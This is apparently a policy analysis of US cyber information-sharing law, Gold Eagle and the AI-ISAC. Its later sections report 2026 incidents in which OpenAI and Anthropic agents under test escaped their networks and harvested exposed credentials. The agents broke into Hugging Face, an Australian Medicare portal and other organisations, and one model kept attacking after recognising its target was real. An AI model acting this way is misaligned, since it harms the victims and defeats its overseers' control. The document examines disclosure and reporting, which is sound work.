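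Developers have also shared findings about model behaviour directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. The tests checked, among other things, whether a model would help with harmful requests or tell users what they wanted to hear. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could test the underlying model. Neither needed a new statute for this, and both accepted that a direct competitor would publish unflattering results.

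This is good evidence that competitors will sometimes cooperate on model behaviour, but weaker evidence that they will report their own failures. Both companies agreed to the tests in advance and risked similar embarrassment, and the models were already on the market, where outside researchers could have found many of the same faults. A developer whose unreleased model misbehaves on an internal system usually gets nothing comparable in return for telling its rivals, who have no way to find out for themselves.

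## Gold Eagle and the planned AI information-sharing centre

AI developers can also report threats to the government, whether or not they belong to the Frontier Model Forum. In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains to developers how to report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities under the 2015 Act. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook added nothing to the Act's protections. A developer that catches someone trying to steal its model can describe the method to CISA and be protected, as long as it meets the same conditions as a bank reporting a phishing email. The playbook therefore helped companies that didn't know whom to tell or what to include, but it didn't help those whose lawyers doubted that the Act covered their information.

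The Trump administration has since planned a sharing centre for the AI industry and launched a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle.

### The AI-ISAC

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. It gave the job of setting up the centre to DHS, the National Cyber Director's office in the White House, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. The centre would spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

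It is harder to decide who should belong to an AI-ISAC than to a banking ISAC, whose members run similar systems and can mostly use the same warnings. An AI-ISAC might include both the developer of a model and a hospital that receives phishing emails written with it. The hospital needs the sender's address and the malicious link, while the developer needs the accounts and prompts used to produce the emails.

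In February 2026 the centre existed only as a draft memo circulating between agencies, with no launch date. CISA's Nick Andersen said officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also hoped to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to build a parallel group later. But the Forum's members had signed their own agreement almost a year earlier. The AI-ISAC might contribute most by including the companies that the Forum leaves out.

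Andersen said the government was still looking for the right balance between official and industry leadership. The choice affects which legal protections members get. If the AI-ISAC is a private body, like most ISACs, the 2015 Act treats a report to it as an exchange between private entities, which is covered by the antitrust exemption but not protected against loss of trade secrets. If it is a government body, members get the protections for reports to the government, but they may also have to use the DHS channel to be safe from lawsuits.

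### Why the government built Gold Eagle

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, and the people who fix them are struggling to keep up. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its monthly updates, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI-driven bug hunting.

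Attackers can use the same models, so a criminal may soon find the same flaw that a company has found. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury was to work with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), companies with AI models are expected to search software for flaws, the software's makers to write patches, and infrastructure operators to install them.

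The order set a 30-day deadline. The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports.

### How a report moves through the system

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check its payment software. The model finds a flaw in an open-source component, which is freely available code that thousands of other products also use. An attacker could exploit the flaw by sending the component a specially constructed file. The bank reports the flaw to Gold Eagle.

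Gold Eagle first has to confirm that the reported flaw is real. It then checks for duplicates, because four other companies may have run a similar model over the same component and reported the same flaw in different words. Without this check, the component's maintainers would have to read all five reports. CISA released the software for these tasks in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

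A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure leads to a case in VINCE, an online platform where the finder, the software's maker and a neutral coordinator can work on a fix in private. The maintainers would write a patch, and all the parties would then announce the flaw together. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* gives simultaneous disclosure as the programme's goal, so that users learn about a flaw and what to do about it at the same time.

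The second half of this process already existed. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and in 2020 it replaced its email-based process with VINCE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). VINCE accepts some reports anonymously. CERT and CISA already share a method for deciding which flaws are most urgent. The new part is the front end, which uses AI to sort more reports than VINCE was built to handle alone.

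Gold Eagle is also supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, so that companies don't all scan the same component, and to warn organisations that use the affected software. The warnings are riskier to handle because a list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. In July officials were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Mayer Brown raised two questions that the White House announcement left open: how long findings would stay among participants, and whether a software company in the programme could warn its own customers about a flaw.

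### Who runs it and who takes part

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with support from CISA and the Department of War, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted the day after the launch that the administration had not said which agency would handle daily operations. In September, an alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), listed all three agencies as managers.

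Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT centre, helped build the intake platform. The institute is a federally funded research centre. Such centres work for the government but are independent of it, and they generally may not compete with private companies. That makes the institute a fairly safe place for competing companies to send sensitive information. However, such centres must fully disclose their affairs to the agency that sponsors them, in this case the Department of War. K&L Gates warns that this could conflict with the confidentiality companies expect when they submit information.

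The White House (2026) credited "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" without naming them. Two days later, WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) told water utilities that WaterISAC was taking part and that they could apply by email to join directly. Around the beginning of August, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* said the system was not available for public use.

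SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and a White House official said Gold Eagle would use the company's Mythos model to look for flaws. But in June the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, before relaxing the order weeks later. Developers are likely to consider that order when deciding how candid to be with the government about their models.

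The agencies do not appear to have published any results since the August release, such as the number of reports received or patches completed. Microsoft's record month is not evidence that the clearinghouse is working, because companies would have used AI to hunt for bugs without it. A large number of reports would mean little on its own, as the AIS totals showed. The time from report to patch and the share of duplicate reports would be more informative.

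### What Gold Eagle needs from the 2015 Act

At the launch, a senior White House official told reporters that the 2015 Act made Gold Eagle possible. The official said that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged."

This is an exaggeration if taken literally, because the agencies could keep the system running if the Act lapsed. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that the agency has a separate legal power to receive information about vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, and the CERT centre was coordinating disclosures 27 years before Congress passed the Act.

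If the Act lapsed, what companies risk by using Gold Eagle would change. Gold Eagle is based on an executive order, so its legal protections have to come from the Act. The antitrust exemption seems particularly useful because competing AI companies may be agreeing on who will scan which software. The FOIA exemption also matters because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed.

Companies would have some alternatives if the Act lapsed. K&L Gates points to the older DHS programme for critical infrastructure information, which separately protects submissions from public disclosure and regulatory use. Wiley's lawyers suggest that the terms of participation could fill some of the gaps, but contract terms would not stop an outsider's lawsuit. Because Congress extended the Act in September, Gold Eagle had not gone through a lapse by early December 2026, and nobody knows how many participants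 would stop reporting during one.

A bank that reports a software flaw might not be fully protected even while the Act is in force. The flaw clearly fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability, but protection may depend on who receives the report. K&L Gates cautions companies not to assume that a report sent through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government or goes through the channel the Act requires.

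The bank's position differs depending on the answer:

- If the report counts as going to CISA through the DHS channel, the bank gets nearly all of the Act's protections.
- If it counts as going to the Treasury, the bank has the protections for government reports but may not be able to have a lawsuit over the sharing dismissed. This is the same gap that affects an unprompted email to the FBI.
- If it counts as going to the university, the bank is probably protected from lawsuits over the sharing, but the FOIA exemption and the limits on regulators start only when the government receives the report.

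DHS could remove much of this doubt by stating publicly that Gold Eagle is part of its designated channel.

Independent researchers who find flaws have weaker protection. The Act protects the sharing of a vulnerability, but a researcher may have broken a computer crime law while looking for it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and any administration can change it.

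### The warning to banks

Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that disclosing vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

The limits of the 2015 Act make this plausible. Suppose the bank reports the flaw in its payment software in March and criminals use it to steal customers' money in May, before the bank has installed a patch. The Act would not block a lawsuit over the theft, and the customers could try to use the report to show that the bank had known about the flaw for two months. Lawyers worried about such dated records before 2015, and AI could produce far more of them. A bank that once learned of a few serious flaws a month might now learn of hundreds, and it would have to choose which to leave unpatched.

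Even with the Act's limits on regulators, a bank may be uneasy about a clearinghouse managed by the Treasury, whose Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Regulators could also raise their demands without reading any bank's report. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) expects that the banking agencies may refer to Gold Eagle in future guidance on how banks should manage vulnerabilities. An examiner might then ask why a bank took six weeks to act on a Gold Eagle warning. New York's financial regulator already recommends that companies review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster.

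That risk falls on banks that receive warnings as well as those that send them. A bank that never joined may face it too, because it might have to explain that decision if the guidance treats Gold Eagle as normal good practice.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, thinks the uncertainty could discourage companies from taking part, especially when a flaw has no fix yet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, he proposed amending the law to shield companies that report voluntarily from the other legal consequences. How far such a change should go is debatable. A rule that a report cannot be used as evidence against the company that sent it would address the risk the lawyer warned about. Full immunity for a reported flaw would go too far, because a bank could then report a flaw, leave it unfixed for a year and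 owe its customers nothing.

### Whether anyone can fix the flaws in time

Security practitioners have mostly criticised Gold Eagle for working on the wrong problem. Companies were already behind on fixing flaws before AI began finding more of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources required to deploy fixes", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. He noted that CISA's catalogue of actively exploited flaws has more than 1,600 entries and that federal agencies miss its mandatory deadlines.

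Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* makes a similar case and adds that Gold Eagle cannot force anyone to patch. The binding directive that gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix critical flaws will probably change behaviour more. The article also argues that Gold Eagle overlaps with several existing federal databases and disclosure programmes.

The administration has given its critics two answers. The first is that Gold Eagle does more than pass reports along. A White House official said a team of government and industry engineers would "triage, prioritize, and fix" vulnerabilities in a way that reduces the risk for the companies applying the fixes. The administration has not disclosed what resources the maintainers of affected software will get. Help with fixes could make a real difference to open-source projects, which often depend on a few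 volunteers. It would do less for a hospital that has a patch but can't take its systems offline to install it.

The second answer is that nobody needs to fix every flaw. At a security conference in August, Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization". Hackaday's figures support him. Microsoft had passed 4,000 vulnerabilities for the year by October, but only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue of exploited ones in the same period. If Gold Eagle could reliably identify the flaws that attackers are likely to use, security teams could safely postpone fixing most of the rest. However, the catalogue records only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and AI may help attackers use flaws that once took too much effort to exploit.

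The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, since removing duplicates and ranking the rest would save people time even if Gold Eagle never writes a patch.

### The loss of the advisory council

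Companies and officials sometimes meet to discuss security weaknesses and agree on plans. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. DHS exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) from those rules, so from 2006 companies could use it to meet officials privately. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025.

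The 2015 Act only partly replaces what companies lost. It protects an indicator that someone shares in a meeting, but it does not make the meeting private, and a general discussion of what the industry should do next may contain no indicators. This could affect AI developers in particular, since officials and companies are still working out what kinds of AI threats to share information about.

In February 2026 CISA was developing a successor to CIPAC. Andersen told reporters that CIPAC's charter had never explicitly covered cybersecurity, and that the new framework would reflect changes since 2006. It would allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and include infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old structure. Companies will want to know whether their meetings will again be exempt from the open-meeting rules. Andersen's reported remarks did not address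 this.

### Which AI reports the channels accept

Gold Eagle mainly collects reports about ordinary software flaws that AI has found, rather than reports about dangerous AI. According to Wiley's lawyers, CISA's guidance directs other reports elsewhere.

| What a company has discovered | Where the company should report it |
|---|---|
| A software flaw found with AI | Gold Eagle |
| A software flaw found by traditional means | VINCE |
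| An attack in progress | Existing incident-reporting channels |
| Its own model acting dangerously or without authorisation | No dedicated channel |

In the case described earlier, a developer's model broke out of a closed test network and copied another company's files. If the model got out through a flaw in the software that enclosed it, the developer could report that flaw to Gold Eagle, and the software's maker could fix it. The report would not need to mention that the model had looked for the flaw and used it without being told to. But other developers would probably want to know that most, since their own models might do the same.

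A lawyer could argue that the model's behaviour is itself a vulnerability, since the legal definition is broad. Even if CISA accepted the argument, coordinated disclosure would be a poor fit, because it connects a finder with a software maker who can write a patch. Here the finder and the maker are the same company, and the fix may take months of retraining.

The AI-ISAC might eventually be more suitable. Nextgov/FCW expects it to carry incident reports tied to AI systems, which could include reports of a model misbehaving. But its stated purpose is to share information about AI security threats, and officials have not publicly committed to having it accept reports of misbehaving models. Separately from Gold Eagle, Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government access to advanced models before release. That might let officials discover some dangerous abilities, but testing a model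 before release is different from receiving reports of what it did inside a developer's own systems.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop that existing channels could probably handle some AI threats, because "phishing is still phishing" when an AI tool does it. He also said that some AI threats might be fundamentally different. A model that attacks a company without any human attacker is a good candidate, and in 2026 several developers had to decide whom to notify about such a model.

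## Unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, though neither developer had intended this. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The companies were training or testing these agents internally, with fewer safeguards than the models they sold to the public, and no criminal was directing them. The developers had logs of what the agents had done, so they were sometimes the only people who could tell the victims about the intrusions.

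Three sets of intrusions have detailed public timelines. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. From April onwards, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests built by the contractor Irregular.

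| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer discovered it | 20 July | About 11 August | 23–24 July |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July (two of three reached by 30 July) |
| Government knew | FBI reportedly knew before OpenAI did | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | No notice mentioned in Anthropic's account |
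| Other developers knew (earliest known date) | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| Public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister | 30 July |
| From intrusion to discovery | 9 days | About 8 weeks | Up to about 3 months |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | About a month | 3 days |

A law that protects companies when they share information mainly affects the time between discovering an intrusion and notifying others, because a company cannot share what it has not noticed. Such a law might also help a little with discovery, if companies avoid searching their logs for fear of what they would then have to disclose. The 2015 Act was in force during all of these intrusions, but that does not settle whether its definitions cover such reports.

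### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, on a network that should have had no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got out of the network and collected login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They used these credentials against Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

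Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity on their research network after an alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public the next day.

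iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* similarly reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

Most of the delay therefore came from late detection. OpenAI told the victim on the day it connected its agents to the breach, which left little time for legal review to delay the notice. Its inquiry of 17 July also suggests that its staff did not yet know about their own agents' role. OpenAI has since installed software that monitors agents' written reasoning and actions, and it estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

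But OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

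These were errors of judgement inside the company, and it is not clear that immunity from lawsuits would have changed the advice given on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages meant.

OpenAI sent one notice quickly. On 6 July, a day after responders found the compromised server, it reported a flaw in the server's software to the software's maker, JFrog. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to software companies. OpenAI apparently had no such routine for an agent that ignores its limits, since its plan of action includes settling who decides on those cases and who coordinates notice to affected parties.

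Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a wider range, 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the signs in May and the week when OpenAI discovered its role and told Hugging Face.

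METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. Early findings would help other developers, who need to know quickly whether to check their own systems and can wait for the full explanation.

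### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by 24 July had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

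In each test, Anthropic had told its model Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the test had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

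Other developers would most want to know how the models reacted to signs that a target was real. The oldest model, Opus 4.7, recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

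Late detection again explains nearly all of the delay. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and Anthropic says live monitoring or closer review of the logs could have exposed it sooner. The three days between discovery and notice included a weekend.

Fear of legal consequences and embarrassment did not stop Anthropic from reporting. At least two victims did not know that anything had happened, so the company might have been able to keep quiet, and telling them gave them grounds to complain or sue. However, OpenAI's announcement had made such a disclosure less damaging. Anthropic could present itself as the company that had gone looking for incidents, and it listed in its post how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. The first developer to report cannot make such a comparison.

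### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case is harder to explain, because OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told anyone in Australia. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from one government health body when it got into the Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI and the government say they have no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

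OpenAI found the breach during a review of old agent activity, prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia's reporting. That reporting does not establish whether Altman knew about the breach.

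On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and alerted the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office heard about the matter nine days after the email. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later, Australian time.

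The government caused some of this delay. Services Australia had not detected the intrusion in June, and its inbox was poorly suited to urgent reports. A known point of contact for AI incidents, staffed at all hours, could have shortened the delay by several days. The 2015 Act did something similar in the United States by making DHS the main entry point for reports, and that part of the model is separate from immunity.

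On 6 October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry why the company had stayed silent for a month. He said OpenAI had wanted to know more about what had happened before contacting the affected organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email supports the second explanation, because it described the incident as a "security vulnerability" in the portal. OpenAI seems to have followed roughly the same routine as it had with JFrog, although this time its own agent had broken into the other party's system.

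Both explanations describe internal judgement, which a protective statute would not change. But Kwon had reason to prefer them, since telling parliament that lawyers had held up the notice would have sounded worse. OpenAI's legal team helped to prepare the email, according to Guardian Australia, but this does not show that the lawyers slowed it down. OpenAI may also have delayed the notice out of embarrassment. It was under heavy criticism over Hugging Face that August and had a motive to postpone more bad news, though nothing Kwon told the inquiry confirms that it did.

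OpenAI did face some legal risk. When Albanese announced the breach, he said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges. In August, OpenAI's lawyers could not have counted on avoiding a police investigation. By November the federal police had not opened one because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

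A later incident is the best evidence that legal fear was not the main obstacle. Around the start of October, OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, although it had no new legal protection. By then, OpenAI had started monitoring its training models in real time and had decided to notify victims before it fully understood an incident. It was also under intense public scrutiny, which made silence riskier. OpenAI could therefore report quickly without new legal protection, but lawyers' worries may still have played some part in August.

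The 2015 Act would have done little for OpenAI here, because a US statute cannot block a prosecution or lawsuit in Australia and the Act does not authorise sharing with foreign powers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions. He complained about the lack of clear expectations, whereas the 2015 Act addressed fear of liability. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review in November but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public evidence on OpenAI's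 motives is therefore mostly Kwon's testimony and the tabled documents.

Detection is also expensive. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 specialised processors. A small developer could not afford a search on that scale, even if the law fully protected its reports.

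### Whether earlier warnings could have prevented later intrusions

Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found breaches that were up to three months old. This is strong evidence that one developer's report can help another. Any claim about what an earlier report would have achieved is an inference.

If OpenAI had warned other developers on 6 July, when it wrote to JFrog, Anthropic might have started its search about two weeks sooner, and its victims could have changed their stolen passwords sooner. The warning would have come too late to prevent the breaches in April. It is unclear whether it could have prevented any of Anthropic's later breaches, because Anthropic has published the month of only the earliest.

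The content of the warning would have mattered as much as its date. Describing the flaw in JFrog's software would not have helped Anthropic, whose models went through a connection that was open by mistake. It would have been more useful to tell every developer to check its logs because agents under test were reaching outside networks. That message need not contain trade secrets or customer data, so it would carry little of the legal risk that worried companies before 2015.

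An earlier warning inside OpenAI might have helped too. The Medicare breach came about three weeks after a team there noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A wider review in late May could have led OpenAI to watch its agents more closely by 18 June. But the Medicare agent was doing research on public websites, so stricter isolation of the cybersecurity tests might not have prevented the breach.

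Irregular was well placed to spread a warning because it worked with more than one developer. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said it had incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that were separate from the Hugging Face attack. If those incidents had the same cause as Anthropic's, an alert from one client in April could have led Irregular to check its test set-ups for all the others. But a shared contractor does not establish a shared cause, and in April neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew there was anything to report.

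To prepare for the next such case, developers could sign contracts that require a testing company to tell all its clients when it finds a dangerous fault in a set-up, without naming the client whose test exposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and its agreement appears to allow reports of this kind. Yet Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted its search, and it mentions no earlier private warning.

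## Which AI reports the 2015 definitions cover

An AI developer can rely on the 2015 Act only when it shares a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure for a cybersecurity purpose. Congress wrote those terms with attacks on computers in mind. They easily cover some of what AI developers need to tell one another, but not some of the most alarming reports, because those concern a danger to people or a fault in a model that has not yet harmed any system.

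DHS updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 without mentioning AI, according to CNAS, which thinks companies share less information because they are unsure what the Act covers. Without guidance on AI, which AI reports the Act covers depends on its definitions, which the U.S. Code's *§ 1501. Definitions* (2020) gives as Congress passed them.

### Six reports to a rival

The table applies the Act's main tests to six reports that a developer might consider sending to a rival, each on a different problem. Three of the results are marked as the author's reading, and a court could reasonably decide those the other way. The other three follow fairly directly from the Act's text.

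| Report | Is there a cybersecurity threat? | Does the terms-of-service exclusion apply? | Is a security control at stake? | Is there a cybersecurity purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Addresses and accounts of a state hacking group that uses the model | Yes, to the group's targets | No, hacking is more than a breach of terms | Yes, the targets' defences | Yes | Covered |
| 2. A flaw that lets outsiders copy a model's weights | None needed, since a vulnerability is enough | No | Yes, the limits on access to the weights | Yes | Covered |
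| 3. A prompt that defeats a model's refusals | Depends on what the prompt obtains | No, if the prompt reveals a vulnerability | Only if the refusal protects a system or its data | Only if the refusal protects a system or its data | Arguable (author's reading) |
| 4. A distillation attack through false accounts | Doubtful | Probably not | Arguably, the checks on new accounts | Partly, but the motive is also commercial | Arguable (author's reading) |
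| 5. A user who wants help with a biological weapon | No | Makes no difference | No | No | Outside |
| 6. A test in which a model deceives its operators, with no intrusion | Usually not | No | Only if the deception could defeat one | Usually not | Outside, unless the deception could defeat a security control (author's reading) |

### The hacking group and the stolen weights

The hacking group is the easiest case. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through" an information system, which need not be the system the attacker wants to harm. A group that gets a model to write malware is acting through the developer's system against somebody else's. The action only has to be one that "may result" in an effort to do harm, so the developer can share what it knows while the group is still preparing.

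The group's internet addresses are the same kind of indicator a bank would share. Its account details are a little harder to classify. An account name is not a method of attack, so a cautious lawyer might put it under "any other attribute" of a threat, the category in which the Act does not override other laws against disclosure. "Malicious command and control" may fit better. The Act defines it as a method for unauthorised remote identification of, access to, or use of a system. This definition is wider than the phrase's usual meaning, and it could cover the accounts because the group uses the developer's model through them without permission.

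But if the group used the model only to write propaganda, the Act would not cover a list of the group's accounts, because nobody's computer would be at risk. This would be true even if the same government was behind both operations.

The second report concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A flaw that exposes them is a security vulnerability. The term includes weak procedures as well as faulty code, so a company's policy of letting any contractor download the weights without a second person's approval could also qualify.

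A developer can tell a rival about a flaw before any theft occurs, but it needs a cybersecurity purpose. That purpose is easy to show if the rival may be using the same software. It is harder to explain if the flaw exists only in the developer's own system, but then the developer has little reason to tell a rival.

### Whether a refusal is a security control

A jailbreak, such as the prompt in the third report, reveals a vulnerability only if the refusal it defeats is a "security control", meaning a control that protects a system or its information. Refusals are technical controls in the everyday sense, but different refusals protect very different things.

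The Act covers a prompt that gets around a model's refusal to show one customer another customer's files, because that refusal protects confidential data. It probably also covers a prompt that gets around a refusal to write malware. That refusal protects other people's computers, and the definition refers to "an information system" without requiring that the company own it. But a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't protect any computer.

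Integrity in computer security usually means that nobody has improperly altered data or software, and a jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights. A developer's lawyer could still argue that every jailbreak harms the model's integrity because it makes the system do something its owner has forbidden. That argument is reasonable, and a judge who sees a jailbroken model as a machine under someone else's control might accept it. But it would also turn any rule about a model's answers, including a ban on swearing, into a security control.

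The terms-of-service exclusion is part of the Act's definition of a threat. The Act lists vulnerabilities and methods of defeating controls separately, so the exclusion is less of an obstacle to sharing AI reports than it appears. Someone who tricks a model into writing a rude poem may have only broken the terms of service, but the developer could still share the weakness the trick revealed, as long as the model's refusals count as a control.

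Because of these distinctions, the Act is less likely to protect a company that reports a jailbreak that works only on questions about biology than one that reports a general jailbreak, even though other developers may need to hear about the biology jailbreak more urgently. A general jailbreak may work on many kinds of refusal, so a developer could test it on a request for malware and report it as a way to obtain malware. The biology jailbreak has no such connection to computer security.

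### Distillation and the terms of service

A typical distillation attack doesn't involve a break-in, so a developer that wants to call it a cybersecurity threat has to identify what the attack harms.

Distillation most plausibly affects confidentiality, since the attacker extracts abilities that the developer did not mean to give away. But the developer sold every answer, and the weights never left its servers. The case for availability is weaker because, although millions of requests may slow the service, DHS and DOJ do not regard slow service as a threat when an authorised customer causes it by using a lot of bandwidth. Distillation through false accounts differs from that example because the account owners were not authorised to use the service.

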